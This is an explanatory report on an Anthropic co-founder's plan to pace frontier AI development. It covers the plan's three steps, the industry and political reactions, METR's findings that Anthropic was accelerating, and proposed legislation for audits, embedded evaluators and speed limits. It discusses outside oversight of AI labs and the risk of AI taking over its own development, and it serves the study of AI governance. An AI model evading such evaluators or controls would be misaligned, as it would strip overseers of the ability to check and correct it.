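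His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He starts with the companies because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

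Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Some critics suspected that the plan was a publicity exercise before Anthropic's sale of shares. Others thought it was far too weak and wanted development to stop.

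Amodei's figures suggest that companies would have to slow down severely to gain much time. If a dangerous level of ability is twelve months away, halving their pace would gain them one year, and gaining two would require cutting it to a third. If that level is six months away, halving the pace would gain six months, and gaining two years would require cutting it to a fifth. If METR is right that Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, halving its pace would only return it to the speed of those years, which few people considered slow.

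Some of the plan has happened. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, the accord calls for outside checks at other companies, and Amodei welcomed the American reporting channel with China. But thezvi says the leading companies aren't giving evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Neither the accord nor the channel limits how fast anyone may improve a model.

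METR's November report doesn't fully support the headlines it led to, which said Anthropic hadn't slowed down. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with an earlier period, and about a month of its visit took place before Amodei published his essay. It did find that Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

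Later that month, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, slow frontier AI development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. If Congress received such a bill in January 2027 and moved at California's pace, the law would apply in January 2028. At New York's pace it would apply in November 2028, and at the pace of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, in April 2031.
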